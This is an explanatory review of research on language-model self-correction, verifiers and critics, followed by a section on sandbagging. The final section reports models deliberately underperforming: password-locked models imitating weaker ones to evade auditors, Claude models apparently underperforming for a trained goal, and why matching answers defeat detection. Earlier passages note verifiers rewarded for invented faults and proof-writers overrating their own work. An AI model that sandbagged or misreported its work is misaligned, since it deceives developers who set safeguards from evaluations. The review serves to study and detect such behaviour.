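| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.4% | 58.0% |

Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal. Both methods start from eight solutions, but revision takes 104 model calls while voting takes eight. The results show that revision can improve a group of answers, but not that it is a better use of computation than generating more answers.

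In an experiment without the criticism step, Qwen2.5-1.5B still reached 55.6%, which suggests that criticism accounts for only 2.4 of the 28.6 points the model gained. The rest may come from working on the problem for longer, or from completing solutions that the first attempt left unfinished.

CorrectBench, the benchmark in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, provides some evidence that how a model uses its tokens matters. On 150 mathematics problems, a single step-by-step solution used about 1,800 tokens and was right 69.5% of the time. Chain-of-Verification, without retrieval, used about 2,000 tokens and was right 75.0% of the time. The difference is only about eight problems, but the extra tokens probably don't explain all of it.

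CorrectBench's most striking gains are harder to interpret. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, average accuracy rose from 18.6% to 40.7% when the model criticised and rewrote its own answers. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The lower initial score suggests that many first answers were incomplete or unreadable to the grader, so the gain may not reflect better reasoning. The benchmark also uses only about 100 questions from each source.

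The effect also depends on the revision method. Another method, designed for use with external tools, lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 86.5% to 67.6% when the researchers removed the tools. Models with long built-in reasoning gained little from most methods, perhaps because they already revise while answering.

On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, Chain-of-Verification corrected 36.0% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers and made 8.0% of its right ones wrong. Claude initially answered 81.3% of the problems correctly, so the gains and losses would have almost cancelled out.

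### Review of an engineering decision

*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on a more practical reasoning task. In each of 58 problems, the model must choose the best of four designs for a system that runs language models on many GPUs. It is given a simulator's recommendation, but the researchers have altered one of the simulator's calculations. The alteration makes the simulator recommend the wrong design in half of the problems and leaves the recommendation correct in the rest.

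After choosing, the model reviews its choice and names any flaw in the simulator that it thinks matters. Each model did every problem three times, for a total of 174 choices per model. GPT-5.6 Sol's review corrected 31 wrong choices and changed 10 correct ones to wrong, a net gain of 12 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Terra's review corrected 17 and made 15 wrong, a net gain of 1 percentage point.

Terra's changes were at least partly systematic. The review made it more likely to reject the simulator's advice, which helped when the advice was wrong and hurt when it was right. Across the 13 models, about a quarter of the responses that identified the flaw still chose the wrong design.

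The gains may not come from reconsidering alone, because during the review the models could open files they had skipped before. GPT-5.6 Sol read the altered code in 4% of its first turns, but had read it by the end of the review in 80% of conversations. Hwang and colleagues did not test an independent second attempt, so their results can't show that revision itself caused the gain.

### Mistakes in a model's own words

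Some failures to correct may depend on who appears to have made the mistake. *Self-Correction Bench* places the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. For example, "The answer is 3" follows the question of what 1 + 1 is. The model then continues, and the benchmark records whether it reaches the right answer. The size of the blind spot is

1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

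A value of 0% means the source of the error makes no difference, and 100% means the model never recovers from an error in its own output. The average for 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. Since the error is the same whatever its source, a lack of knowledge can't explain the gap.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Reasoning models, which showed little or no blind spot, are trained on examples that often use words like "Wait" and "However" dozens of times, while ordinary training examples usually contain none. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

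The 64.5% applies to errors that the researchers inserted, many of them obvious. When the researchers presented errors that models had made naturally as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Changing the apparent author therefore seems to help with only a small share of real mistakes.

It is also less relevant to an output rewriter, which normally receives the finished text as input. Tao and colleagues already presented the earlier answer as someone else's in their prompts, and the models still failed to improve.

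### Stronger and weaker revisers

Tao and colleagues also had people and models revise one another's answers. People's revisions rarely made answers worse overall, even when the original answer came from a stronger model. Models tended to move answers towards what they would have written themselves. Their revisions improved people's film ratings, which were originally less accurate than the models', but made most other models' ratings worse. In mathematics, only DeepSeek-R1, by far the strongest model, improved answers from most sources.

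In another test, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 revised their mathematics answers after seeing each other's, for up to five rounds. A model improved only when the other was stronger, and only in the first round. The two made different mistakes on about 30% of the questions, but the stronger model still did not benefit from seeing the weaker one's answers.

In the extreme case, the reviser ignores the draft and writes its own answer. The final accuracy is then the reviser's own, which is higher than the generator's only if the reviser is the stronger model. A strong reviser's revisions should therefore be compared with its own direct answers. In Xiang and colleagues' programming test, GPT-5.5's drafts still passed slightly less often after Claude's review (89.7%) than Claude's own programs did (91.4%).

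### Are stronger models' mistakes harder to correct?

In Li's study of grade-school mathematics, DeepSeek-Chat was the most accurate model but corrected only 16.7% of its wrong solutions, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for Claude 3 Haiku. Li proposes that strong models make fewer calculation errors, so more of their remaining mistakes come from misreading the problem or choosing the wrong method. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal those mistakes.

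This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected five, so its true rate could be from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' rates. The models also classified their own errors. DeepSeek's reported shares (44%, 33% and 22%) cannot be fractions of 30, so they probably cover only some of its errors. Claude 3 Haiku also fits the explanation poorly. Only 37% of its errors were calculation slips, compared with 62% for GPT-3.5, yet it corrected slightly more.

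Other results are mixed. DeepSeek-R1 was the strongest model in Tao and colleagues' mathematics test and had the highest recovery rate, though it was given a signal that its answer was wrong. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Gemini Pro corrected 9% of its wrong answers to open-ended reasoning questions, while weaker models corrected 14% to 24%. On multiple-choice questions from the same benchmark, it corrected 25%, close to the highest rate among the other models.

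Li also reports that models corrected their mistakes less often when told where the mistakes were. The recovery rate fell to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and 12.8% for Claude. DeepSeek recovered eight solutions with the hints, up from five, although the paper says the hints hurt every model. Li's finding seems to contradict Tyen and colleagues, but the locations in Li's hints came from the models themselves and could be wrong.

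### When a wrong step needs a new solution

A corrector can often replace a wrong date without changing the rest of a paragraph, but in a chain of reasoning, later steps depend on earlier ones. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, Christina has invited 16 friends to a party. She needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of them won't come, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 subtracted the four absent guests and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75. This counted the absences twice, so its answer was nine bags and $18 instead of 12 bags and $24.

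Changing $18 to $24 would fix the answer but leave a calculation that doesn't lead to it. The corrector has to remove the subtraction and redo everything after it. If GPT-3.5 had only multiplied incorrectly, the corrector could have kept the plan and changed only the later numbers. When a model misunderstands the question, there may be nothing worth keeping.

GPT-3.5 reached $24 on its second try, but it wrongly identified its mistake as assuming 0.75 bags per invited guest, which is the rate given in the question. It had solved the problem again without finding the error.

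Tyen and colleagues' repair method also writes a new solution from the wrong step onwards, which can be risky even when that step is correctly identified. In one of their examples, PaLM 2 left "hypochlorite" out of an intermediate list while sorting four words, but its final list was complete and in the right order. Restarting from the faulty step might improve the reasoning but produce a worse answer. A corrector can avoid losing the right answer by keeping both solutions, but it then needs a reliable way to choose between them.

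## Flawed reasoning revised with critics and verifiers

A verifier judges whether an output is correct. It can choose between an original solution and its revision, and it can also point out what to fix. Models seldom improve their answers by revising without outside feedback, but they correct more of their mistakes when the mistakes are pointed out to them, so the success of a revision depends heavily on how well the verifier locates mistakes.

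Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop of this kind for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a school competition that requires complete proofs. One model writes, checks and revises each proof, with a different prompt for each job.

### The Olympiad loop

1. The model writes a proof. The prompt stresses rigour and tells it to present a partial result if it can't find a full proof.
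2. The model reviews and improves its draft. This mainly gives it more room to work, since Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request and almost always used them all on the first draft.
3. The model acts as the verifier. It checks the proof step by step and lists the faults, but must not fix them.
4. The model can review this list and remove false complaints. This step is optional.
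5. The model revises the proof to deal with the complaints, and the process returns to step 3.
6. The system accepts a proof that passes verification reliably, and gives up on one that still has serious faults after many rounds.

The verifier sorts faults into two classes. A critical error breaks the logic of the proof. An example in the prompt is the claim that if *A* > *B* and *C* > *D*, then *A* − *C* > *B* − *D*. With *A* = 5, *B* = 4, *C* = 3 and *D* = 0, the claim would imply that 2 > 4. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be right but whose argument is incomplete.

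After a critical error, the verifier skips the steps that depend on it but still checks independent parts of the proof, such as a separate case. After a gap, it assumes the step's conclusion is true and continues checking. One report can therefore cover faults throughout the proof.

The system accepts a proof only if it passes all five runs of the verifier. This makes sense because a false alarm usually leads only to another round of revision, while a missed error ends the process with a bad proof. Huang and Yang observed that the verifier rarely missed critical errors but sometimes objected to nearly trivial steps. They did not measure how often either happened.

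### One proof through two revisions

Here is an invented example. The task is to prove that if *n* is odd, then *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 24. The model writes:

> *n*³ − *n* = (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1). Since *n* is odd, *n* − 1 and *n* + 1 are both even, so the product is divisible by 4. It is also a product of three consecutive numbers, so it is divisible by 6. A number divisible by 4 and by 6 is divisible by 24.

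The last sentence is a critical error, because 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24. The verifier reports this, and the model revises the proof:

> *n*³ − *n* = (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1). Since *n* is odd, *n* − 1 and *n* + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so their product is divisible by 8. One of the three consecutive numbers is divisible by 3. Since 8 and 3 have no common factor, the whole product is divisible by 24.

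Every statement is now true, but the proof doesn't explain why the product of two consecutive even numbers is divisible by 8. A strict verifier would report a justification gap. The third draft adds that one of the two even numbers must be a multiple of 4, and the proof is ready for its five checks.

The verifier's initial feedback located the error but did not include a correction. The model still had to use its own mathematics to derive that it needed a factor of 8 instead of 4.

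### Results with and without the loop

With the loop, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. Huang and Yang report this as 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%. For comparison, they cite a test by the evaluation project MathArena, in which each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem and chose the best one for human grading. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

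The comparison doesn't control for computation, because Huang and Yang could run the whole loop several times on a problem. But 32 attempts are already a lot, so extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain the difference. MathArena also ran the loop independently on a 2025 competition for university students, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the loop and 57.7% without it.

The loop failed on Problem 6 with all three models. The task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. Gemini found an arrangement with 4,048 tiles, then tried to prove that no smaller number would work. It assumed that each tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares, but a tile can be to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right of it in another.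 No revision could have fixed the proof, because 2,112 tiles are enough.

### Checking the verifier's complaints

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier instead of only prompting one. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to list the faults in a proof and then score it. If *s* is the mathematician's score and *s*′ is the verifier's, the reward for a properly formatted report was

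reward = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

This rewards the right score even when the fault the verifier reports doesn't exist. In the example above, the verifier could reject the first draft for a wrong factorisation, though the factorisation was correct, and still receive the full reward. A rewriter that acted on this feedback would change a correct step and leave the real error.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians had graded some of the verifier's reports to provide its training data. With *m* as the meta-verifier's grade, the reward became

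reward = (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*

The verifier now gets little or no reward for a correct score supported only by an invented fault. The average quality of its reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier also measured this improvement, so the verifier may partly have learned to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly.

The model that wrote the proofs had a related problem. When it had to write a proof and evaluate it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier could easily find flaws. Its reward therefore included a score for honest evaluation:

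reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × evaluation score

A model that writes a worthless proof and describes its faults accurately can score 0.24. If it claims the proof is perfect, it scores 0. A correct proof with an accurate evaluation scores 1, so the model does best by finding and fixing faults before it answers.

As the proofs became harder to grade, the researchers automated the grading too. The verifier examined each proof many times, and meta-verifier votes determined whether the faults it reported were valid. A proof received the lowest score that enough valid reports supported, or full marks if no valid fault remained. The researchers sent unclear cases to mathematicians or dropped them from the dataset. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. This was possible because checking a reported fault is easier than finding one.

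For competition problems, the system started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then paired the best proofs with reports of their faults, wrote revisions, and repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. According to expert graders, it solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified real faults in its proof but could not repair them.

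### How often verifiers are wrong

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Mathematicians had marked the faults in each proof. The last column of the table counts a rejection only if the verifier's explanation also agreed well enough with the mathematicians' analysis.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason |
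|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

The last column matters most for rewriting, because a repair depends on knowing what to fix. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections had inadequate explanations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best combined score, 65.1 out of 100, for accepting valid proofs and rejecting flawed ones for the right reason.

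GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about things like notation and steps that mathematicians normally leave out. It also accepted 112 flawed proofs. About two thirds of these contained reasoning errors, and most of the others were incomplete or had other structural faults. GPT-5.5 rarely made structural errors in its own proofs but missed them when checking these, so a model that avoids a kind of error may still fail to spot it.

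These rates apply to difficult cases. Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which an automatic verifier gave inconsistent verdicts, so the same models would probably do better on randomly selected proofs.

The researchers also trained their own verifier and tested it on 94 proofs held out from training. A single check rejected 77.0% of the flawed proofs and accepted 81.4% of the valid ones. Requiring a proof to pass eight checks raised the rejection rate for flawed proofs to 85.0% and lowered the acceptance rate for valid ones to 79.4%.

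Fifteen percent of the flawed proofs passed all eight checks. If the checks had made independent mistakes, fewer than one in 100,000 would have passed (0.23⁸), though only about 19% of the valid proofs would have passed either (0.814⁸). The verifier evidently tends to repeat its mistakes on a given proof, so passing five checks, or even 64, is weaker evidence of validity than the number of checks suggests.

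The chance that a proof that passes is valid also depends on the share of drafts that are valid. If only 100 of 1,000 drafts were valid, the system would accept about 79 valid proofs and 135 flawed ones at the eight-check rates. A loop that keeps producing drafts until one passes could easily stop at a flawed proof.

### Failures on research problems

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for open research problems, designed around seven failures seen in earlier attempts.

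| Failure | Remedy in QED |
|---|---|
| A model checks a proof with its own reasoning in view and accepts it too readily | The verifier sees only the problem and the finished proof |
| A proof cites a theorem that doesn't exist, or misstates a real one | The verifier checks every source and its exact wording |
| A proof explains the easy steps and calls the hard one "clear" | The writer must mark the key steps and prove them in full |
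| The model changes its plan whenever it reaches a hard step | One agent makes the plan and another writes the proof |
| One verifier has to check too many things | One verifier checks the structure and another checks the details |
| The proof answers a different, often easier, question | The verifier compares the two statements word by word |
| One model has particular blind spots | Several models can write and check proofs |

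In a revision loop, there is a particular risk that the model will change the question, because weakening a claim is an easy way to resolve a complaint. The first draft in the invented example proves that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 12. A model could make the proof valid by changing 24 to 12 in the claim, but the proof would no longer show what the user asked for.

Experts contributed 18 research projects, and QED solved five of them without human help. In the runs that used GPT-5.5 to write and check the proofs, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidates, and experts agreed with all 17 decisions. That agreement is better than GPT-5.5's results on Kong and colleagues' benchmark would suggest, possibly because QED divides up the checks. But the sample is small. Even if 16% of the proofs that QED accepts were wrong, all 17 would still be correct about 5% of the time. An and colleagues also don't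 report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound.

The evidence for the individual remedies is weaker. The researchers tried two probability problems without some of the remedies and described what went wrong, such as a proof that relied on a theorem from unpublished notes. They did not measure how much each remedy improved the success rate.

### Critics of code

A critic describes faults in words, and either a person or a model can act on the description. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, to help people review code written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the training:

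1. Contractors put subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and wrote a description of each one. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts.
2. Models wrote several critiques of the altered code, and the contractors ranked them. They already knew about one serious bug, so they could easily tell which critiques had caught it.
3. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

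Reviewers preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also caught more of the planted bugs than the human critics did. Those critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, though the researchers say better human reviewers surely exist.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. A search procedure let the researchers choose between longer and shorter critiques, but the longer ones made more false complaints as well as identifying more real bugs.

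Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, and could delete or edit them, wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's own and included fewer false complaints. If a rewriter acts on the critique, this kind of human check can keep it from changing code to fix a bug that doesn't exist.

CriticGPT could also find faults that people had overlooked. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of these answers.

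Newer models have not made code review reliable. The reviewers in Song's 2026 experiment missed many of the planted errors. In a test by Xiang and colleagues the same year, GPT-5.5 broke more of Claude's programs than it fixed. Running both versions of each program on a good set of tests and keeping the original unless the revision did better could have prevented much of that damage.

### Scoring a critique by its correction

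A critic can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that human evaluators found this problem in an earlier benchmark that scored critiques by their verdicts. They judged about a third of the critiques with correct verdicts to be low quality.

Tang and colleagues instead have the model write a critique and a corrected solution, and score the critique by whether the corrected answer is right. This tests whether the critique is useful, but a model could score well by ignoring the original solution and solving the problem itself. The researchers adjusted the prompt and added a check to discourage this.

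In the main test of correcting other models' work, about half of the supplied solutions were right, so a corrector that never changed anything would score about 50%. The table compares each model's score with its accuracy when it answered the same questions directly.

| Model | Answering directly | Correcting supplied solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 61.0% |
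| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 65.6% |

All six models improved on the supplied solutions, but four would have done better by ignoring those solutions and answering the questions directly. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, gained the most from having a solution to correct, but its score for answering directly may be misleadingly low. It got only 20.1% on a set of college mathematics problems where every other model got at least 40%, which suggests the grader could not read some of its answers.

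Critiques can also leave out something the model can detect. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to summarise texts, judge whether a summary was flawed, critique it and revise it. In one example of the task, a summary says a story takes place in a medieval kingdom, but the king turns out to be Steve from Minecraft. The critique says the summary should mention the video game, and the revision adds it.

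The researchers then had a model write two summaries and compared two ways of choosing the better one. In the first, the model estimated how likely each summary was to be flawed. In the second, it wrote a critique of each, and people judged how serious the reported fault was. The first method chose better summaries, so the model had information about their quality that its critiques did not convey. Larger models did not clearly narrow this gap.

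The result varied by task, with choosing by critique working better on addition and reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues also suggest that a model might sometimes recognise a careless writer's style without detecting any specific fault. A rewriter could use such a warning to discard a draft or ask for another, but not to decide which sentence to change.

### Model verifiers, tests and proof checkers

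A system can also get its feedback from a program. A test suite runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A proof checker such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in a formal language.

| Source of feedback | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Model verifier | Errors in plausible arguments, often the same ones each time it checks |
| Test suite | Faults that the chosen inputs don't trigger |
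| Proof checker | Differences between the formal statement and the intended one |

In one of McAleese and colleagues' examples, a function should open only files in a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with that name. Tests with one file in that folder and another in "/etc" would pass, but the function would also open files in "/safedir-old". CriticGPT identified this weakness from the code, but a test would reveal it only if somebody tried a similar folder name.

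Tests are even less suited to checking a proof. A program could confirm that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 24 for every odd *n* up to a million, but this would not reveal the error in the first draft of the invented proof, because the claim is true and only the reasoning is wrong.

*Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback from the proof assistant Lean to guide repairs. The system writes a plan, states each step in Lean with a placeholder for its proof, and then replaces the placeholders one by one. Lean reports any errors after each change. A separate agent accepts the result only if the whole file compiles and no placeholders remain.

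The next table compares the system, running on Claude Sonnet 4, with the same model writing a complete proof in one attempt.

| Problems | Claude Sonnet 4 alone | Ax-Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 5% | 51% |
| Abstract algebra | 8% | 64% |
| Quantum theory | 40% | 96% |

Error reports account for only part of the gains. Ax-Prover could also make up to 200 model calls per problem and search a library for useful theorems. On the hardest competition problems, it made about 100 tool calls per attempt, about 31 of which used Lean to check the code.

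A proof checker's verdict applies only to the formal statement it receives. Another program had translated most of the competition problems into Lean, and some of the translations were faulty. Ax-Prover reported some of these, but Lean can't check a translation against the original problem. If the translation of the invented problem had 12 in place of 24, Lean would accept a correct proof of the weaker claim. A person or a model still has to compare the formal statement with the original.

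A small error can undermine several mathematics papers. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts about 372 problems, and it withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and that two others failed because they relied on a related construction. OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, repairing proofs in some and correcting statements or clarifying assumptions in others.

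### When the loop solves the problem again

When a proof fails verification, QED's planning mode has three options:

- If the plan is sound but the proof contains errors, it revises the proof.
- If the plan has gaps, it changes the plan and writes the proof again.
- If the whole approach is wrong, it makes a new plan from scratch.

The first option is editing, as long as the revision keeps the correct parts of the proof. The third is solving the problem again, although the system can still learn from the failed attempt. The second can be either, depending on how much of the plan the revision keeps. In the invented example, both revisions kept the factorisation and changed only the steps that followed. If the model had switched to a proof by induction, it would have kept only the question. Olympiad Problem 6 also needed a new solution, because Gemini was trying to prove a false answer.

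Stronger models' failed proofs may more often need a new solution. Among GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs on Kong and colleagues' benchmark, 43.6% used the wrong strategy or misread the problem, and 27.7% had errors in the reasoning. For a weaker model, the shares were 27.1% and 45.8%. This fits Li's explanation of why strong models' mistakes may be harder to correct.

Starting over too soon is also a mistake. On two probability problems, QED's simpler mode kept switching strategies and never finished a proof. When the system had to follow a plan, it produced proofs of 15 and 20 pages that experts accepted.

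Whether a flawed proof needs an edit or a new solution affects which models can correct it. A less capable model may be able to add a missing reason to an existing proof, but to replace a failed approach, it has to be able to solve the problem itself.

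## Deliberate underperformance

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, means that a model intentionally performs below its ability without giving any sign of it. This differs from an honest reasoning error, in which the model tries to reach the right answer and fails.

Suppose a company asks a model to check a program for security flaws, and the program contains one. The model can fail in several ways:

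- Inability: it reads the code carefully and misses the flaw.
- Low effort: it skims the code and misses the flaw, but would find it if the company told it to take longer.
- Refusal: it declines to check the code.
- Sandbagging: it is able to find the flaw but reports that there is none.

A refusal is obvious from the text. In the other three cases, the company could receive the same sentence, "I found no security flaws."

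*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of sandbagging, where a model holds back on safety work, from hiding a dangerous ability during a test. Developers use such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, so if a model hides its hacking skills, they might release it with too few safeguards.

Sandbagging can start with the developer or with the model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a malicious developer could train a model to fail tests, and a careless one could do so by accident while trying to remove a dangerous ability. Mahran (2026) cites in *What Lies Beyond Perception* a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus appear to have underperformed to serve a goal they had acquired in training.

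### An audit of five models

Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether investigators could catch sandbagging models. One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, scored below their ability on some tests. A secret password restored their performance, which showed that they still had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning, to mislead the investigators.

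A second team of three or four people had to find the sandbaggers, with access to the models' weights, the test transcripts and a weaker model that they knew to be honest. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read outputs, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activations. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To win, they had to present clear evidence and put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbaggers and at 50% or less for every honest model.

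| Model | Truth | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The investigators judged one of the five models correctly without training and two with it. They would have got three right by calling every model honest. The win rule rewarded confident estimates, so the investigators probably exaggerated their percentages, but they also wrote after the first phase that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy.

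Cedar escaped notice because it imitated a weaker model. One question was how many items in a list of possessions, including five trombones and four chairs, were musical instruments. With the password, Cedar gave the right answer, 11. Without it, Cedar miscounted and answered 8, and nothing about the mistake suggested that it could count. The weaker model also miscounted, and answered 6.

Some models were also wrongly suspected of deliberate underperformance. Yew was a copy of the weak reference model, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The investigators expected more from a model of its size, so they found it suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. Baobab scored 49.9% on a set of hard science questions, and a model analysing its transcripts treated a score so close to half as a possible sign that the result was deliberate.

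Prompting was no more reliable. The investigators tried many prompts, including Bible verses, to see whether a model's score would jump, but some honest models gained more than Cedar did.

The investigators also used probes, small classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. The probes correctly gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's habit of using double negatives, and the investigators did not trust them enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later work in which such probes varied between models and generalised poorly from one kind of deception to another.

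### Training on one correct answer

In the second phase, the investigators repeatedly trained the suspect model on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a test question. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its password, and the investigators raised their estimate from 25% to 96%. They ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking test where it was underperforming. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, restoring its full performance.

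Whether a demonstration restored a model's ability depended on the task it came from. Cedar, which underperformed on many tasks, also improved after training on most other tasks. Oak, which underperformed on only one task, did not improve after training on others, and this is partly why the investigators wrongly lowered their estimate for it. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not restore either model's ability.

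Proving that a model was hiding its ability is harder than restoring that ability, because honest models can also improve under the same treatment. The honest model Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the honest reference model gained 10 on some reasoning tasks. The investigators also kept the training stage with the highest test score, which probably inflated all of these gains a little. Even for a real sandbagger, the gain is a poor measure of how much ability it was hiding, since Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points.

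A developer who only wants to measure what a model can do does not need to know whether a gain from training came from hidden ability or ordinary improvement. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training models on the test tasks as a precaution.

Another method adds random noise to a model's weights to try to disrupt the underperformance before the ability. After the game, the researchers tried this on Cedar and Oak. At the best noise level, accuracy averaged 1.09 times the normal score where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 times where they were not. The difference was too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger.

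The audit has several limits:

- The sandbaggers were artificial. Their makers trained them directly to underperform, so they did not have to reason about it, and a reader of their reasoning had nothing to find. A model that worked out its own plan might be easier to catch, or it might resist the investigation.
- Both sandbaggers came from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B.
- There was only one team of investigators, and only ten models across the main game and a practice round. In the practice round, which used simpler models, the team caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no honest model.

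The audit is good evidence that concealment can work against a serious investigation, but it doesn't show how often concealment would work. The success of training is also less certain than it looks, because a model with goals of its own might perform well whenever it seemed to be in training and underperform elsewhere. A later artificial model, which Finke and colleagues built to be harder to catch, resisted prompting and light retraining but not more extensive training.

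### Why matching answers carry no evidence

The investigators might have done better with more time or sharper readers, but there is a limit that no reader can pass. Suppose someone has to decide whether an answer *y* came from a strong model that is hiding its ability or from a weak one. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

P(hiding | *y*) / P(weak | *y*) = [P(*y* | hiding) / P(*y* | weak)] × [P(hiding) / P(weak)]

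The last bracket is the odds before anyone reads the answer, and the first is the factor by which the answer changes them. If both models have a 20% probability of answering 8 to the question about instruments, the first bracket equals 0.2/0.2, or 1, and the odds don't change. If the probabilities match for every answer to every question, even a thousand answers leave the odds unchanged.

An imperfect imitation leaves evidence, but usually very little in any one answer. Suppose the hiding model picks option D on 30% of four-option questions and the weak model picks it on 25%. One D multiplies the odds that a model is hiding its ability by 0.30/0.25, or 1.2, and any other answer multiplies them by 0.70/0.75, or about 0.93. If a model answers D to 300 of 1,000 questions, and the answers are independent, these factors combine to about 600 to 1 in favour of hiding. A corrector that receives one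 answer at a time doesn't have access to this combined evidence.

Even a ratio of 600 to 1 only compares two particular models. An honest model that happens to favour the letter D would produce the same evidence. Mahran proves a formal version of both points. If a model imitates a weaker one exactly, no evaluator who sees only its behaviour can tell them apart. If the imitation is inexact, an evaluator may be able to show that the two models differ, but needs an assumption about how honest models behave to conclude that one of them is deliberately underperforming.

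*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) models a series of evaluations that ends early if the model starts to look too dangerous. It proposes a statistical test for whether the resulting scores fit sandbagging or incompetence. The test is only as reliable as the paper's explicit assumptions about how a model sandbags.

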